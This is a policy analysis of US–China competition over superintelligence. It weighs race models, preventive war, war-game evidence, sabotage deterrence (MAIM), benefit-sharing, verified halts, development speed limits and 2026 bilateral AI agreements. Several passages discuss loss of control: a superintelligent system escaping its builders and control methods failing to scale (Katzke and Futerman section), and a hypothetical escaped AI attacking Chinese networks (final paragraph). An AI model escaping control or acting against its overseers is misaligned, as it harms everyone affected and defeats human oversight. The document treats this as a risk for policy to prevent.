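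The danger in the third row is the same as in the second row, but finishing second in the race is much worse. Racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, since a country can use AGI that someone else has built. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world would disagree. If it convinces itself and its rival that the loser will be subjugated, that belief can make both race when they might otherwise have held back, even though AI has become no more powerful and no safer.

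The game is zero-sum only if A and B add up to zero and c is zero. In the third row the prize is zero-sum, but racing still leaves the two countries a combined 6 points worse off than not racing. Calling the race zero-sum leaves out this loss.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to race if the other does. Suppose, in the first row, that ordinary AI also earns each country 1 a year if neither races and 0.8 if both race, while a country racing alone earns 1.5. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the threat is enough to keep both from racing. At 50 per cent it fails, because AGI may arrive before one country can punish the other for racing. Governments that believe AGI is close therefore have less reason to trust each other, even if they are wrong about the date.

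Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a more pessimistic game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of striking first makes the competition worse. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes accumulating dangers to both sides, such as misuse and misalignment. The two models differ on whether repetition helps, which suggests that the result depends on what the countries can do to each other between rounds. In both, shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

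A government cannot use either model to estimate how large that danger is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same payoffs. If one government thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will race, and the second will then have to race too. Abraham and colleagues suggest other changes to their model that might matter. For example, a country that rushed might cause a minor accident, provoke a public backlash and end up slower than its rival.

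### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman argue, without estimating the danger, that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. The case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, because otherwise coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, because otherwise no rival would be racing.

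Katzke and Futerman see three dangers if both assumptions are true: a rival may go to war to stop the project, the winner may lose control of its AI, and the AI may destroy democracy in the country that built it. A country has to avoid all three to win in any useful sense. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, to take an arbitrary figure, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

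They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that the first assumption makes it more likely and worse. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to be far better than the other advanced AIs of its day, which suggests that it had improved very quickly. Methods that kept its predecessor under control might not work on it, and its builders would have little time to develop new ones.

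The argument about democracy resembles Forethought's warning about coups. The few people in charge of an AI that could overpower China could also use it to overpower the rest of the United States.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would still race. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory no better than a loss of control. Building is therefore the safer choice for the United States. But if China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, American restraint would leave humanity with only a 2 per cent chance of that disaster. The United States would be raising that chance to 10 per cent to avoid defeat. In the earlier model, a team with these preferences has an enmity of 1.

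Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 89 per cent. The threshold is this high mostly because of the large gap between 10 and 2, which they infer from the three dangers but do not measure.

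Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive. A more cautious supporter of racing might think this only 10 per cent likely and still want the United States to be first, as insurance. A rival that shared this estimate would have less reason to start a war, and a less powerful AI would be less dangerous if it escaped. Because all three dangers shrink along with the expected advantage, Katzke and Futerman would have to weigh the dangers against the advantage to show that racing as insurance was a mistake.

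### Preventive war

Of the three dangers, war depends most directly on what a rival believes. A government that expects to be at another's mercy may decide to fight while it still can. Fearon explained in the 1990s how a commitment problem might keep bargaining from preventing such a war. The rising state would like to promise not to abuse its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise.

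Suppose that two countries equally share something worth 100. A war today would do 10 worth of damage to each and give each an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 40 to either side. One country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It offers to let the other keep its 50, which both would prefer to a war. But once it has the advantage, it can take all 100, and no court or alliance can stop it. If the other country sees more than a 20 per cent chance of losing everything if it accepts, it does better by fighting now.

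A full nuclear war would do far more damage. If the damage to each side were 45 instead of 10, the weaker country would fight only if it thought defeat was more than 90 per cent likely. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker would have less destructive options. It might use a cyberattack or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the other side would not risk its cities by responding with nuclear weapons. They think such options could make an attack more likely, because it would seem less likely to cause a nuclear war.

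Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a victorious United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, has the same commitment problem. China would have to accept the promise just as it was losing the power to enforce it.

Katzke and Futerman describe three conditions under which a country could race without much risk of war. The first is that its rivals have not realised what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the country would have less reason to hurry. The second is that the project is secret, but it would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. The third is that the rivals think they could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, since a rival that can steal the leader's work will keep up, and one that cannot may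 attack.

The first condition is weaker than they suggest. A supporter of racing could argue that the United States should get ahead while China's government is uninterested in superintelligence, because that may change. The public evidence on China makes this a reasonable argument for steady progress but a poor one for announcing a national race, because the announcement would be the surest way to interest Beijing in superintelligence.

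War could also begin by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. One country might already have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Both could therefore enter a war expecting to win. A race would also speed up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state falling behind might be tempted to let AI make decisions about nuclear launches.

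### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned in 2018 about the effects of talk of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer.

Abraham and colleagues' coordination game shows how this could happen. In the second row of the table, a country does better to hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will race below one in three. Suppose both governments put the chance at 20 per cent, so neither races. An American president then gives a speech about winning, which raises China's estimate to 40 per cent. China starts to race, American intelligence reports it, and the United States follows. Officials in both countries conclude that they were right to be suspicious.

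In the first row, however, the speech would make no difference, because both countries would already be racing. Whether such speeches are dangerous therefore depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. People who think the dangers of AI are small should expect a race whatever politicians say. Speeches are a greater worry for people who think the dangers are large, provided that governments agree.

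Talk of a race can also reduce the influence of people in China and the United States who want to slow down, because they risk looking as if they are helping the other side. The technology policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials".

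These are single incidents, and they don't show that either government changed its policy because of what the other said. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also questions the origins and influence of the arms race metaphor. The effect of the metaphor is hard to separate from the effect of actions. The 2022 chip controls would have given China reason to distrust the United States even if no American had mentioned a race. The talk hasn't made cooperation impossible either, since Trump and Xi still discussed joint guardrails in November 2026.

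### Evidence from simulations

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation in which people make these choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on the games. Two teams represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to divide its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. A team can win by meeting its own goals, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

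The players usually divided into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Races were often destabilising, with the losing side taking military action to stop the winner from using its most advanced AI. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety while giving it little priority in private. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Players sometimes made hasty agreements near the end of the game, but one side then broke them and started a cyber or military conflict in the last few minutes. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

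In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which produced a multipolar outcome rather than a single winner. When this happened, the players had run the risks of a race for an advantage that nobody obtained.

Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that a state losing the race might attack, but the evidence is weak. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the paper reporting the findings, and they acknowledge that their views may have steered the stories. Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The players also faced no real consequences,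 such as the loss of a city, for their decisions.

The facilitators themselves became much more worried that a race would lead to war, but also more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They concluded that the losing side attacks partly because of the commitment problem, since nothing guarantees its survival after the other side wins.

The games cannot show whether talk of a race causes one, because they put every group of players in conditions that resemble a race. A fair test would put some groups in the same situation without the language of winning and losing. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play the president's national security advisers during an AI crisis, could be adapted for this. Researchers could also survey randomly chosen people, having some read about AI as a race and others read about it as a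 shared problem, and then ask both groups what risks they would accept.

Experiments with simpler games suggest that a game's name can affect how people play. In 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that students were roughly twice as likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game as when it was called the Wall Street Game, even though the payoffs were the same. But the students were playing for small sums and had only just heard the name, while governments can judge the stakes using large staffs and years of intelligence reports. The evidence that talk of a race affects national AI policy is therefore thin, though the mechanism is plausible.

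### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that moving quickly could make war less likely by leaving less time for a fatal misunderstanding. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. States that cannot distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other.

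She also expects AGI itself to help. It could predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If both sides used similar systems and got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Whether a shorter wait for AGI is safer depends on how much hurrying raises the risk of war. If the chance of war is 2 per cent a year and AGI is 20 years away, the chance of war before it arrives is 33 per cent. Halving the wait would reduce this to 18 per cent if the yearly chance stayed the same, but would increase it to 40 per cent if the rush raised the yearly chance to 5 per cent. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, hurrying would save less time.

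Her argument also rests on the assumption that governments will be able to see each other's progress from test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She concedes that a state that hides its work may gain an advantage over one that does not. A race for a decisive strategic advantage gives both sides a strong reason to hide their work. Without openness, moving faster would only give each side less time to find out what the other was doing.

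Kreps expects openness to prevent wars that begin in ignorance, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it encourages teams in a close race to take fewer safety precautions. Both could be right, since governments that could see they were level might be less likely to fight but more likely to build an AI that neither could control. Even a forecast shared by both sides would not necessarily prevent a war. If it correctly showed that one country would soon be able to dominate the other, the weaker country would have more reason to attack.

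### Rivalry without the words

Another reply to the critics is that the two countries would be racing anyway. The United States named China as a strategic competitor in its 2017 National Security Strategy, when few officials had heard of AGI, and Republicans and Democrats have both treated China as one ever since. The two countries also disagree about Taiwan and the South China Sea. On this view, politicians are describing an existing race, and softer language would only hide it.

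This is a good explanation of why the United States and China compete, but not of why they would compete for world domination in particular. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than 40 years, but they signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 because each thought that trying to escape retaliation would make both less safe.

The reply also suggests that better language could have only a limited effect. If American politicians stopped talking about a race, their companies would still compete with each other, and Chinese companies would still try to catch up. Governments could more easily change what each country expects to happen if it comes second. A country that expects losing the race to make it poorer and less influential has much less reason to cut corners or start a war than one that expects to be conquered.

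## Alternatives to winning: sabotage threats, agreements and shared benefits

A country that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage has alternatives to seeking one itself. It can try to stop anyone from getting far ahead, make losing the race less harmful, or find a way for both sides to trust a promise to slow down. Each approach changes one of the assumptions that make racing look necessary.

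| Approach | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | The lead | Rivals attack any project that pulls too far ahead |
| Resilience | The prize | A leader gains less power over countries that can withstand its attacks |
| Shared benefits | Enmity | The loser also gains from the winner's success |
| A verified halt | Trust | Each side can check that the other has stopped |
| A speed limit | The lead | The leader gives up some of its lead to work on safety |

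### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. If a state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

The proposal is partly a forecast. Governments will not wait quietly while a rival builds something that could disarm them, and AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Since the attacks are likely anyway, they want governments to make them more predictable by following a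 series of steps:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Secretly disrupt its training runs.
3. Attack its data centres openly with cyberweapons.
4. Destroy data centres or their power supplies physically.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with the mildest steps gives the leader a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether stronger measures are needed.

For the threat to work, a government must be able to see what its rival is doing, know when to act, and do enough damage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

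The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, doubts that this threshold would work. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that AI takes over research gradually. If a laboratory automates 70 per cent of its research one year and 75 per cent the next, neither step looks like a reason for war. A foreign government would also struggle to measure these shares. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

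Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because a state that shuts down another's power grid knows it has done something extreme, but a laboratory that automates a little more of its research may not know how the Chinese government will view the change.

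Sabotage might also do too little damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

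An attacker can remove a project's lead without stopping the project, though. Three attacks that each delay the leader by two months would cancel a six-month lead. But the leader can retaliate with sabotage of its own. If sabotage halves the speed of both projects, a six-month lead becomes twelve months, but the stage from the crossover point to superintelligence also takes twice as long. The leader then has the same chance of a decisive strategic advantage as before.

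In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask whether anyone would believe a threat of sabotage. They note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI with the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

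In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller also warned that the threat of sabotage could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side hurries because the first to reach superintelligence might be able to block an attack.

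Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other and fear a sudden breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would make them more likely. Their better argument is that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. It forces the leader to spend money on defences, may push it towards safer methods, and shows how determined it is.

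Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the forecast:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

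Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a forecast. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the case most likely to lead to a major war. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a policy could have a fair chance of success and still be very dangerous.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that MAIM also requires laboratories to keep out terrorists while remaining open to spying and sabotage by rival states. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government that believed AI might decide the world's future would be unlikely to leave its laboratories exposed on purpose.

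### Making a lead less dangerous

Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, in which countries make themselves harder to defeat. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Both would also protect their power grids, improve their cybersecurity, and prepare to keep operating during an attack. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is similar. It seeks neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

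This approach has an advantage over MAIM because a country can strengthen its own defences without its rival's permission. Much of this work would also help against terrorists and against AI systems that escape control.

It depends, however, on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, a promise not to attack would do little to calm its rival. Two of his recommendations also conflict. Hiding and dispersing data centres would protect them from attack but make it harder for the other side to see what happens inside them.

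### Sharing the benefits

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that developers should collaborate, because they would then have less reason to hurry or fight and could share ideas about the control problem. He proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence "should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted people to accept the principle early, so that it would have time to become a settled norm.

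A company could apply it through a windfall clause. The company would keep its profits up to a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute the rest to everyone. If it earned three trillion dollars in a year, each of the world's eight billion people would get about $250. A state could similarly promise to share the excess if its output ever exceeded, say, 90 per cent of the world's.

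Bostrom thought the clause would cost companies almost nothing, since hardly any would expect to reach the limit. That is less true now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that takes such figures seriously would, by agreeing to the clause, give up money its investors expect to receive.

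Sharing the benefits works by reducing enmity, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the loser's share must be large to make much difference. With a lead of 0.2 and nothing for the loser, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. It falls only to 70 per cent if the loser gets 25 per cent of the gains, to 40 per cent if the loser gets 40 per cent, and to zero if the loser gets 45 per cent.

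Real governments might settle for less. If a government values resources by their square root, like the cautious state in the earlier example, a guaranteed half of the gains is worth 71 per cent as much to it as all of them. It should therefore prefer the half unless its chance of winning everything is above 71 per cent.

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom lists ways to give rivals a stake in each other's success. Companies could own shares in one another, run joint research projects or promise to collaborate. In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he goes further and suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Foreign shareholders would then have less to fear from an American success.

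These measures fit competition between companies better than rivalry between states. A share gives its owner part of the profits but no protection from the country where the company is based. If the American government took control of a leading laboratory, it could cancel Chinese shareholders' rights. States' promise to share output above 90 per cent has the same weakness, because a country that large might already be too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

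Declarations of shared ownership can also lose support. Max Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 called space the "province of all mankind". The superpowers agreed to this before either had landed anyone on the Moon, much as Bostrom hoped developers would accept his principle before anyone had won. But a senior American space official later denied that space was the "common heritage of mankind".

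### Halting AI and checking that it has stopped

If both countries would rather hold back than race, their main problem is trust. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it. Barnett and Scher then want a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers understand how to control superintelligence.

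They rate the danger of war as low under a halt, and as high under both sabotage threats and an American race for dominance. These ratings are their own judgements, based on the view that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone less worried about extinction would give more weight to the medical and economic benefits that a long halt would delay.

Any agreement of this kind needs verification, a way to check that the other side is keeping its promise. Inspectors could start with chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Abecassis suggests limiting advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, both of which are easier to observe than what an AI can do. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that report a chip's location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

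Inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out what they are being used for. The same data centre could serve customers by day and run AI researchers at night, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn commercial or military secrets. China has another reason to hide some of its chips, because smugglers brought them in against American law.

A limit based on chips would also become outdated as algorithms improved. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips, and better algorithms make each chip six times as productive every year. After three years, training an equally dangerous system would take fewer than 500 chips. A halt would slow this progress by shutting down most large experiments, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

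Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches a cheat before the cheat gets too far ahead to stop. If a secret project needs a year to gain a decisive strategic advantage and inspectors usually find such projects within three months, the other side has time to respond. But if an intelligence explosion takes only weeks, the same inspectors would be too late. Two other proposals from 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill's global convention and *AI 2040: Plan A*, face the same problem.

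Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM's threat of sabotage as a way to enforce a treaty, since a state is more likely to accept limits if it can punish a rival that breaks them. MIRI would rather apply that pressure to chip factories and large data centres, long before anyone has automated AI research.

### Slowing the leaders down

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development.

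The speed limit bears most directly on a decisive strategic advantage. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would allow four to six generations a year. A fixed wait also rules out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, which requires ever shorter generations. According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

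The leader would lose part of its lead during the wait if its rivals did not wait too. People and older models could keep working, so a 90-day wait would delay the leader by less than 90 days. But if each wait delayed it by even two months, two would delay it by four months, more than the lower estimates of the American lead. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China might object, as Stalin did to the Baruch Plan, that the leader was asking for restraint while protecting its own advantage.

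*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had a cool reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics of the companies had similar doubts about Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the leading company decide how that competition should work. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) called Trump foolish for rejecting regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

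The charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a speed limit would first bind the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. If the person proposing a rule stands to gain from it, that is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce it, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

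Anthropic has started working with independent evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Companies can drop voluntary measures when competition gets harder, so a law would matter more. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may change the politics.

### What the United States and China have agreed

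American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI safety again in 2026, even as Trump promised to win the race. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held an AI dialogue in September while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he called for safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

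The visit nevertheless produced two written commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' statements. The first is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and the second is a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements match closely, although the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

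China's account of the talks contained more. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi as telling Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The quotation doesn't show whether Trump agreed.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced mostly remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more specific in a television interview, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

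Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval in a war. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

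None of these commitments limits how far ahead either country may get. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. For example, if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could tell Beijing that they had not ordered the attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them, and the two governments have not yet agreed on inspections that would help it decide.
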